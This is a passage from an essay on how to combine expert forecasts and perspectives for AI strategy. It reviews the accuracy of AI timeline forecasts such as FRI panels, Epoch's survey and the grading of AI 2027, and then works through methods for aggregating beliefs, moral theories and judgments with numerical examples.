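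Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, found a similar pattern. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that would happen, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Nobody can score these AGI forecasts yet, and the short-term misses don't show how much to adjust them.

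Other crowds did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
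| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of these medians were nearly exact, and the medians for software repairs and public concern were too high. When the median was wrong, forecasters had sometimes relied on the same argument. For example, many expected low scores on Cybench because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking.

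The FrontierMath forecasts suggest that who is in a crowd can matter more than the averaging. Todd joined FRI's panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The earlier crowd of 421 had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the score was 94%.

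Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd has a stake in the answer because he argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans generally by 2030. However, he agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now.

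If company leaders predicted slightly faster AI progress than occurred and superforecasters predicted much slower progress, the truth lay between their forecasts. Averaging the two would have given an error well below the mean of their separate errors, but not necessarily below the leaders' error, which was the smaller of the two.

### Longer horizons

All of these outcomes came within about three years of the forecasts, while much of AI strategy concerns decades. There is little evidence about forecasts over such long periods. When Muehlhauser reviewed earlier long-range forecasting exercises for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019, he found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and he usually had no simple baseline to show how difficult the questions had been.

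In a paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, so useful forecasting skill can extend decades ahead on some subjects. Specialists had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed fast lately, so the result for nuclear weapons may overstate how well specialists can predict it.

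### *AI 2027* and other single models

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relies almost entirely on the opposite method, describing month by month how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

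AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario against its first year. For each quantitative prediction, the authors estimated the speed of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted speed. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method, or roughly 65% in their summary. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They trusted those figures less because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule.

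Individual predictions missed in different directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but the leading companies were zero to two months apart rather than the predicted three to nine. They were grading their own work, though they published the numbers so that others could check them.

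At 65% speed, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, so the explosive year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

Later evidence makes it less clear that the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast, and the answer still depends on what one measures. By October 2026, Todd put the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, citing an update from the AI Futures Project. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Its authors now all expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In *The Most Important Charts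 in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario implies, and that the gap grew between June and October.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have also moved away from relying on a single line of evidence. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation of coding. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

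Other single models have erred in both directions. Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model of AI timelines that predicted spending and the cost of computing quite well. But according to a retrospective that a reader quotes under the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could achieve, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to a factor of about 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. This and several smaller errors made the model's forecasts too slow. In a long chain of argument, one wrong step can ruin the answer. Cotra still came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025, so the failure of one model doesn't show that its author forecasts badly.

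Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, is a famous success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the later scenario, says he got nearly everything right about the next few years. The exceptions include American limits on chip exports and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came earlier than he had predicted. But people remember that scenario because it did well. *2025 in AI predictions* collects bold predictions that did not come true. For example, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a famous open problem in mathematics that year.

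### What a few cases can show

The 2022 tournament and FRI's later panel show that respected forecasters can all greatly underestimate the pace of AI progress, and that averaging their forecasts doesn't correct this shared error. We therefore can't take for granted that perspectives on AI have no large bias in common. The panels were weakest when the underlying trend was changing, like the epidemic forecasters who missed the start of a new wave.

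The cases don't show that averages of opinion about AI will always be too slow. Most of the misses come from a few years of one technology's history, so they are close to a single observation. If the panel's errors on any two AI questions have a correlation of 0.8, twenty questions provide about as much information about its bias as 1.2 independent ones. Forecasters also learn, and Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025. Anyone who now adjusts every panel forecast toward faster progress to make up for past misses could overshoot.

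They also don't show that following one scenario is better. The panels and *AI 2027* mostly answered different questions at different times, but the crowd of 421 allows a rough comparison on two subjects. For SWE-bench Verified, the crowd predicted 88% by the end of 2025 and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of the year. Both were too high. On revenue, the scenario's $18 billion for OpenAI alone exceeded the crowd's forecast for three companies combined, and was much closer to the truth. But *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after most of the crowd had answered, so it may have used newer information. A fair test would need many scenarios, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a panel answering the same questions on the same day.

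### Finding the better perspective in advance

So far, past accuracy hasn't identified who is right about AI's long-term future. If it had, there would be a strong case for following those people instead of averaging. FRI found that participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with the risks they expected by 2100, whether from AI or anything else. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate.

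This is weak evidence for averaging. The low correlation means that we can't use the available scores to choose between the camps, but one camp may still have the better argument and be more likely to be right.

Muehlhauser says that an inside view, which means judging the arguments directly, works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases to learn from. His example is the speed of computer processors, which rose steadily for decades and then stopped rising around 2004 for physical reasons. Someone who understood the physics could have avoided the mistake of extending the trend.

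A commenter suspected hindsight, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the industry's earlier forecasts. The industry had warned of the right obstacles years ahead, with roughly the right timing. But the researcher found nobody who had said the slowdown would definitely happen, and the industry's own targets for processor speed stayed far too high for several more years. Even the experts who had written down the better perspective in advance did not fully act on it.

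Todd faced a similar choice in early 2025. AI progress had sped up the year before, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or the older, slower one would return. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too slow. They were still reasonable given what he knew, and they would have limited his error if the slower trend had returned.

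More evidence will arrive in 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. FRI will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the more distant future.

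## From combined forecasts to a choice of action

Todd's forecasts were about halfway between a fast trend and a slow one, which limited how wrong he could be. A plan halfway between two others may not limit the risk in the same way, because doing half of each can achieve nothing. Someone using several perspectives to choose an action can average the beliefs and then choose, count how many perspectives favour each action, or average the actions. These methods can give different answers.

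### Beliefs, votes and compromises

Suppose we have three equally credible perspectives on plans A and B. Two imply that A is better by 1 unit of value, and the third implies that it is worse by 10. Averaging the beliefs gives (1 + 1 − 10)/3, or about −2.7, so B is the better choice. A vote picks A by two to one. Averaging the actions puts two thirds of the money into A and one third into B, if the plans are divisible.

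The vote is the same average with every difference set to plus or minus 1. Cluster thinking falls between the vote and the full average. Here, limiting the third perspective's difference to 1.5 would leave A ahead, and limiting it to 3 would leave B ahead. The choice between A and B therefore depends on the limit, which someone has to set by judgment.

Perspectives that differ only about a probability can produce the same conflict. Suppose evacuating a town means a loss of 1, and a flood means a loss of 20 if everyone has stayed, so evacuation is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 5%. Three equally credible forecasts put that chance at 2%, 2% and 20%. The town would stay if it went by a majority vote or by the median, which the COVID-19 hubs used to keep out absurd forecasts. But the average is 8%, which makes the expected loss from staying 1.6, so the town should evacuate. Following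 the majority avoids a needless evacuation if the 20% came from a faulty gauge, but it discards the most important information if the 20% came from the only forecaster who knew about a cracked dam.

### When splitting the money helps

A compromise is worst when a plan needs full commitment to work. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios and a plan for each. Each plan produces a benefit of 10 in its own scenario and nothing in the other, and it works only if it gets the whole budget. Fully funding one plan has an expected benefit of 5, but splitting the budget produces nothing because neither plan works.

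Let f(x) be what a plan pays in its own scenario when it gets a share x of the budget, with nothing for no money. Funding one plan fully has an expected payoff of f(1)/2, and an even split pays f(½) in either scenario. The split is therefore better only if

f(½) > f(1)/2

which means that half the money must buy more than half the benefit. If half the budget bought 7 of the 10 units, splitting would yield 7 for certain. If it bought exactly 5, splitting would have the same expected payoff as choosing one plan, though it would remove the risk of getting nothing. An averaged forecast has a guarantee of this kind whenever the loss function is convex. An averaged action has one only if returns diminish.

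When one scenario is more likely, splitting the money can still help, but the best shares need not match the probabilities. Suppose the first scenario has an 80% chance, and each plan produces a benefit of 10√x in its own scenario, where x is the plan's share of the money. Putting everything into the first plan yields an expected benefit of 8, and an even split yields about 7.1. The best split gives the first plan about 94% of the money and yields about 8.2. It is best because the last dollar in each plan adds the same expected benefit.

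A large funder can often escape the problem. With twice the budget, it could fully fund both all-or-nothing plans and get 10 in either scenario. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, spread its money across several causes because it thought it could transform each of them and that concentrating on one would bring rapidly diminishing returns. Its 2016 post *Worldview diversification* doesn't treat reducing risk as a sufficient reason to diversify. The funder saw no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy for a bet that did no good, as long as the bet had some chance of doing a great deal of good. A funder that makes many grants can also learn from the early ones.

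An actor with one irreversible choice has fewer of these options. A company that publishes a model's weights, for example, can't recall the copies. But such an actor can sometimes wait before choosing. In the example with plans A and B, suppose that waiting lowers the payoff by 0.5 and would reveal which perspective is right. The actor would then choose A in the two cases where it is better by 1, and B in the other. The average gain over choosing B immediately is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. Waiting is therefore better on average than choosing either plan immediately, although it isn't the best option under any single perspective.

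### Failing rarely or failing badly

Readers of GiveWell's 2014 post raised the same problem about cluster thinking. Robert Wiblin conjectured that it improves the median outcome and fails less often, but that its failures fall in the cases that matter most, so it may lower the average outcome. For example, a rule that gains 1 unit on nine decisions out of ten and loses 20 on the tenth has a median gain of 1 but an average loss of 1.1.

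Wiblin imagined a charity that promotes space colonization at a time when people think the solar system is all that exists. The charity scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact but loses to another charity overall. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The charity already has full marks for potential impact, so its score can't rise and the decision stays the same.

Karnofsky replied that this reaction isn't necessarily wrong, and that an ideal reasoner who maximised expected value could have it too. In his formal model, if a general view of charities gives a value of 10 with an uncertainty of 10, and the space argument gives 20 with an uncertainty of 20, the combined value is 12. If the stakes become a hundred times larger, the space estimate becomes 2,000 with an uncertainty of 2,000, and the combined value falls to about 10. That is reasonable if the larger number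 comes from more guesswork, but much harder to accept if a reliable measurement has raised the stakes. A discovery like Wiblin's might also change the general view of what charities can achieve.

Karnofsky also denied that cluster thinking improves the median at the expense of the average. He gave the example of a drunk person with an argument that jumping from a height has a high expected value. That person should ignore the argument however large the claimed benefit, since any correction for drunkenness would come from the same impaired judgment. The example shows that giving large claimed benefits full weight can cause disasters too. It doesn't show which style does more damage overall, and neither man had a scored record of decisions that could show this. Wiblin thought that relying only on sequence thinking could make someone fanatical, and he knew nobody who favoured just one approach.

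Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected that one uncertain but grave consideration should be able to outweigh several trivial ones. In his example, one side has considerations of weirdness, rudeness and company policy, and on the other side someone can imagine a way for the action to cause a nuclear meltdown. If the trivial considerations are worth 7 units in total and a meltdown would do a million units of harm, even a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown means an expected harm of 100 units, so counting considerations would give the wrong answer.

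He had a similar worry about scoring charities on several criteria. Suppose an opera charity gets 1 out of 5 for the value of its work and 5 each for its staff, its transparency and its ability to use more money. A vaccination charity gets 5 for the value of its work and 3 on each of the other criteria. The opera charity wins by 16 points to 14, because the scale allows vaccination to be at most five times as valuable as opera.

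Karnofsky replied that under his rule, certainty only limits a perspective's weight, so a moderately certain warning about something grave can still influence the decision. He thought this largely dealt with the opera case, though he could imagine preferring a particular opera charity to a particular vaccination charity. In his formal account, he also endorses the rule of taking precautions against the most threatening risks people can think of, even without precise estimates. An engineer who points to a faulty valve could therefore win the argument, but Karnofsky and Beckstead could still disagree about a warning based on imagination alone.

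### Weighting estimates by their precision

Beckstead also tested Karnofsky's formula, which weights each estimate by one divided by its squared uncertainty. He supposed that one model values an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11/0.0101 ≈ 1,089

The second model gets about 1% of the weight, although it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Swapping the two uncertainties would raise the answer to about 9,911. Beckstead didn't think such a large change was justified.

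Weighting by precision works well for repeated measurements of one quantity. If one scale reads 10.0 grams with an uncertainty of 0.1 and another reads 10.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, the weighted average is 10.04. The object has a single mass, and the uncertainties describe how far a reading may fall above or below it. Another commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that these weights are best for uncorrelated errors even if the errors don't follow a bell curve.

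Physicists average measurements of particles in this way, but first they check whether the measurements are compatible. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) divides each measurement's squared distance from the average by its squared uncertainty and adds up the results. The total should be about one less than the number of measurements. If it is much larger, the physicists may decide not to use the average. With two measurements, the total should be about 1. It is 0.8 for the two scales and about 8,000 for Beckstead's two models. The combined value of 1,089 is nearly 9 standard deviations from the first model's estimate and 89 from the second's, so it is very unlikely under either model.

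The formula's result also depends on the scale. Each of Beckstead's models has an uncertainty equal to 1% of its estimate, so on a logarithmic scale they are equally precise and the combined value would be about 3,162. On the ordinary scale, the larger estimate gets less weight only because it is larger. This happens whenever uncertainty grows in proportion to the estimate, so precision weighting then favours the perspective with the lower estimate of the stakes.

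Karnofsky found the answer of 1,089 reasonable, because the first model is far more confident that the value is low than the second is that it is high. He thought the example seemed wrong only because the two distributions barely overlap. His definitions offer another defence, because an estimate's uncertainty is meant to cover how much it would change if someone improved the model and added whatever was missing. Someone who took both models seriously could hardly believe that neither estimate would change by more than a few per cent, so at least one of the uncertainties must be much too small. On this reading, the formula is sound but its inputs are impossible. That doesn't help much in practice, because a person who invents the uncertainties can easily make them too small.

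Costello (2023) criticises the physicists' method for assuming that accuracy doesn't vary between experiments, and notes that statisticians usually recommend allowing for such variation. The standard way to do this is to add the same extra variance to every estimate. If we add enough to make Beckstead's two estimates compatible, they get almost equal weights, and the combined estimate is about 5,500 with an uncertainty of about 4,500. This range represents the uncertainty better than the original formula's result of 1,089 with an uncertainty of 10.

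Even 5,500 may be a poor compromise. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews models that allow for occasional very large errors. When two sources conflict sharply, models based on bell curves typically produce a value between them that contradicts both. As the conflict grows, results from the heavy-tailed models typically stay close to one source and wholly or partly discount the other. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued similarly under Karnofsky's post that if two confident models give radically different answers, one of them is probably badly wrong, and people should re-examine their assumptions.

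### Telling errors from real differences

Limiting an extreme verdict is right when such verdicts are usually mistakes. Karnofsky wrote that if one component of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, the likely cause would be a coding error. He also described how reasoning can produce such numbers without a bug. Someone hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, feels too unsure to assign this a probability below one in a million, and concludes that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. The enormous result comes entirely from a reluctance to use small probabilities.

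When you choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. This problem is called the optimizer's curse. For example, if ten charities all have a true value of 100 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate will be about 131 on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy, quoted in Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019), is to combine each estimate with a prior view of what the true values are likely to be. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, mostly deals with the problem by adjusting key inputs sceptically before it calculates anything.

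Such adjustments shrink a large difference without capping it. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* uses a funder's estimates to extrapolate that, unless one heavily discounts animals, campaigns for cage-free hens are about 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Adjusting for robustness reduces this to perhaps 100 times, which is still easily enough to decide between the two. Under Karnofsky's sandbox, by contrast, the size of the claimed difference would not matter.

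A ceiling does harm when large differences are real. Karnofsky admitted he at first resisted the argument that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it seemed to rest on a naive chain of logic. He later decided that people had researched it more thoroughly than he had realised.

How much to limit an extreme estimate therefore depends on how common real differences of that size are, compared with errors that look the same. Suppose 1% of projects are a thousand times as valuable as the rest, and analysts always recognise them but mistakenly give the same estimate to 5% of ordinary projects. A thousandfold estimate is then wrong 83% of the time, but the expected value of a project that receives one is still about 169 times that of an ordinary project. If only one project in a million is that valuable, the expected value is just 2% above an ordinary project's. A median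 or a vote could dismiss the estimate in both cases, which would sacrifice most of the expected value in the first case and very little in the second.

Measured results from comparable projects can show how widely true values vary. Later checks of past estimates can show how often the extreme ones were right. An independent team can also repeat the analysis with different data. In the first example, if a second team had an independent 5% chance of making the same mistake and got the same result, the probability that the difference was real would rise from 17% to 80%. It would rise much less if the second team had copied the first team's assumptions.

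It also helps to find the step that produces the gap. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suspected that many enormous differences arise because people consider the greatest possible benefits of one cause but not the other, for instance by counting future generations for only one. If the gap disappears when both causes are treated the same way, the comparison was faulty. There is little reason to limit a gap that comes from a well-measured quantity and remains under any plausible change to the other inputs.

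A perspective's disagreement with the others is weaker evidence that it is mistaken. The Particle Data Group cites a study of inconsistent measurements in physics, in which it was not unusual for the outliers to be right and most of the data to be wrong.

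## Weighing values and strategies instead of predictions

Perspectives on AI strategy often include answers to moral questions, such as whether a government should accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe for future generations. No experiment can settle such a question in the way that later experiments can confirm an outlying measurement in physics, so methods that work for combining predictions may not work for combining these answers.

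### No outcome scores a moral view

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money can do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She cannot learn from the outcome whether she chose rightly, so she has no way to weight moral views by their past errors, as the COVID-19 hubs could with their models.

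If moral questions have right answers, Condorcet's jury theorem could still apply to them, because it doesn't require a scored record. But the theorem assumes that voters are usually right and that they err independently, and both assumptions are doubtful here. Nobody can measure people's moral accuracy without already knowing the answers, and whole societies have accepted slavery. People also learn their morals from the same families, religions and books. Consulting several moral theories instead of several people doesn't restore independence, because philosophers test the theories against many of the same intuitions about particular cases, so a mistaken intuition can distort all the theories in the same direction.

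A separate reason to weigh several moral views is to avoid doing something seriously wrong. MacAskill and colleagues recommend, as a default, choosing the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the average strength of the reasons for an action across moral theories, weighted by the probability that each theory is right. In one of their examples, Sophie thinks that ordering factory-farmed chicken is probably slightly better than not ordering it, but she is unsure whether animals have rights. Suppose she gives 70% probability to a view on which ordering is better by 1 unit and 30% to a view on which it is worse by 20. The average is 0.7 − 6 = −5.3, so she shouldn't order it.

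The weights work as in Bayesian model averaging, but the calculation is a way for Sophie to act sensibly while she remains unsure. It doesn't cancel errors or bring her closer to the moral truth, so the evidence that averaged forecasts are more accurate doesn't support it.

### Comparing value across theories

Sophie's calculation assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both views. A moral theory usually doesn't settle this, because multiplying all its values by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks actions or gambles. Dividing the animal-rights view's values by 20 would leave its recommendations unchanged, but Sophie's average would become 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and she should order the chicken.

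The problem arises even for closely related theories. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Assuming that saving a life is worth the same on both theories doesn't give a single exchange rate between them, as MacAskill and colleagues show using a version of prioritarianism that counts the square root of each person's years of life. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 units to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to a prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, they are worth 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units. Equating the two values makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

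Suppose a doctor finds utilitarianism and prioritarianism equally plausible and has one dose of a drug, which would give a 64-year-old 12 more years or a 16-year-old 9 more years. On utilitarianism, treating the older patient is better by 3 units. On prioritarianism, treating the younger one is better by about 0.28 units. At an exchange rate of 9 utilitarian units per prioritarian unit, the prioritarian difference is worth 2.5 utilitarian units, so the doctor should treat the older patient. At a rate of 16.5, it is worth 4.7, so the doctor should treat the younger one.

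An exchange rate that looks natural can also give one theory nearly all the influence. MacAskill and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism supports the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the policy wins unless the probability of total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion.

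MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think some comparisons are clear. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count presumably assign the same value to a human life. For theories with no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance across the available options. Like the limit in cluster thinking, this prevents a theory from dominating just by assigning enormous values.

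If the theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, which scores each option by the number of options a theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. They weight these scores by each theory's probability. In their example, a manager chooses between applicants A, B and C. He gives 30% probability to a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to one that ranks them C, A, B. C wins. If A withdraws, B wins, because theories with 60% of the probability rank B above C, although nothing about B or C has changed. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this drawback.

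*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) warns against drawing quick practical conclusions from moral uncertainty, partly because people can reasonably choose different ways of comparing moral theories. Other proposals don't require a common unit for comparing them. Some treat theories as delegates in a parliament, with votes in proportion to their credibility, and others treat them as parties bargaining over the decisions that matter most to each.

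### Following one's favourite theory

The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to act on the one that seems most likely to be right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this approach, called My Favourite Theory, in 2014. It is the moral counterpart of following the single best model.

Critics of My Favourite Theory object that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose you give 55% to a theory that values one action at 5 and another at 4, and 45% to a theory that values them at 1 and 4. My Favourite Theory recommends the first action, though that action gains only 1 unit if the first theory is right and loses 3 if the second is right. Defenders reply that these units belong to different theories, so calling the possible loss larger assumes the comparison that is in dispute.

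Another objection to My Favourite Theory is that its result depends on how people count theories. Someone may be almost certain of prioritarianism but divide that confidence among many versions of it, each less likely than utilitarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, they should then follow utilitarianism, even if every version of prioritarianism supports the opposite choice. An equally weighted average has a similar problem, because a school of thought gets more weight when it is split into more variants. Gustafsson replies that it may be a real weakness in a theory if people have to choose arbitrarily between many versions of it.

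Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he imagines someone who finds theories T₁ and T₂ equally likely and is about to read a new argument for one of them, without knowing which. The argument will raise that theory's probability to 60%. The person will then choose between a safe action, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

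My Favourite Theory recommends the risky action in either case. But if T₁ is right, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support T₁ and a 40% chance that it will support T₂. On T₁, always taking the risky action therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always taking the safe one. The same calculation applies to T₂. So the person follows a plan that is worse on both theories, and we can show this without comparing the theories with each other.

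The result depends on the argument being fairly weak. If it raised a theory's probability above 75%, the risky plan would be better on both theories. The case is also odd because the argument determines which actions are available, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated case without this feature. He argues that variance voting and the Borda rule have the same problem. Refusing to compare value across theories can therefore lead to bad choices whether someone follows one theory or combines several.

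### Majorities that contradict themselves

Combining judgments can also produce inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a funder is considering a campaign for a law requiring safety tests of AI systems. The campaign is worth funding only if companies would otherwise neglect such tests and the law would make them test properly. The funder consults three perspectives.

| Perspective | Companies would neglect tests | The law would work | Fund the campaign |
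|---|---|---|---|
| History of regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical analysis | Yes | No | No |
| Market analysis | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each perspective is consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure always gives consistent results if it must accept every consistent combination of views as input, treat all the people or perspectives alike, and apply the same rule to every proposition.

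A cluster thinker who compares conclusions would not fund the campaign, but someone who settled each premise by majority and then followed the argument would fund it. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each perspective independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, funding the campaign is the right decision, and voting on the premises leads to it 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises leads to wrongly funding the campaign 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion.

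The contradiction doesn't arise if the perspectives can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all those that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majorities are then consistent. If the number of perspectives is odd, the majority agrees with the middle one about everything. The funder's three perspectives can't be arranged this way, because each is alone in its answer to one of the three questions and would have to be at one of the line's two ends.

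The funder can also avoid the contradiction by averaging probabilities instead of counting votes. If yes means 100% and no means 0%, each premise has an average probability of 67%, and the probability that both are true is 33%. These figures are consistent, and the funder can weigh a 33% chance of success against the cost. Multiplying the averages for the two premises would give 44%, which is too high because two of the three perspectives accept one premise and reject the other. Averaging the probability that each perspective gives to the whole argument is therefore better than averaging each step and multiplying.

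### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Strategic perspectives usually combine beliefs about what will happen with values that rank the outcomes. Averaging the beliefs and the values separately can lead to rejecting a plan that every perspective supports.

Suppose a new AI law seems worth passing from both a safety perspective and an industry perspective. From the safety perspective, regulators will probably enforce the law strictly, which would be good. Lax enforcement would be bad because it would create false confidence. From the industry perspective, regulators will probably enforce the law laxly, which would be good because companies could stop worrying about harsher laws, while strict enforcement would be bad. The table shows the value of passing the law relative to having no law, on a scale that we assume both perspectives share.

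| Perspective | Chance of strict enforcement | Value if strict | Value if lax | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90% | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Industry | 10% | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Separate averages | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The law has a positive expected value on both perspectives, but after separate averaging its value is −2 whether enforcement is strict or lax.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that this conflict is general. They assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values, and that it accepts any belief all members share. If the group must also never override a unanimous preference, it has to take its beliefs entirely from one member.

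Averaging each perspective's final expected value avoids the problem. A plan with a positive expected value on every perspective always has a positive average, which in the example is 0.4. But the group may then be unable to justify its choice by any single set of beliefs and values. No probability of strict enforcement makes the law worthwhile on the averaged values, because they are negative whether or not enforcement is strict.

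The economist Philippe Mongin questioned whether such agreement deserves respect. He called it spurious unanimity, because people agree on the choice only when their disagreements about facts and values happen to offset each other. In the example, the law is worthwhile on the safety perspective's values only if the chance of strict enforcement is above 83%, and on the industry perspective's values only if it is below 17%. If both perspectives used the same probability, at least one would oppose the law, and at 50% both would.

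This is a strong reply when one person is weighing the perspectives, because at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong. The agreement between the two perspectives is then no evidence that the law is good. Anyone who relies on agreement among several perspectives should therefore check whether each would still support the conclusion under the others' forecasts.

In later work, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a group can still average beliefs and values separately if it has to respect fewer kinds of unanimous agreement. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds the requirement that the group's beliefs respond properly to new evidence, and finds that the group must then take an ordinary average of values but a geometric average of beliefs, as in the method that averages the logarithms of the odds.

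For example, suppose one perspective gives strict enforcement a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. Regulators then hire many inspectors, which both perspectives consider nine times as likely if enforcement will be strict as if it won't. Their probabilities rise to about 99% and 50%, and the ordinary average of those is 74%. But averaging the original probabilities first gives 50%, which the same evidence raises to 90%. Geometric combination gives 90% in either order. Both methods still require putting the perspectives' values on a common scale.

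### Plans whose parts depend on each other

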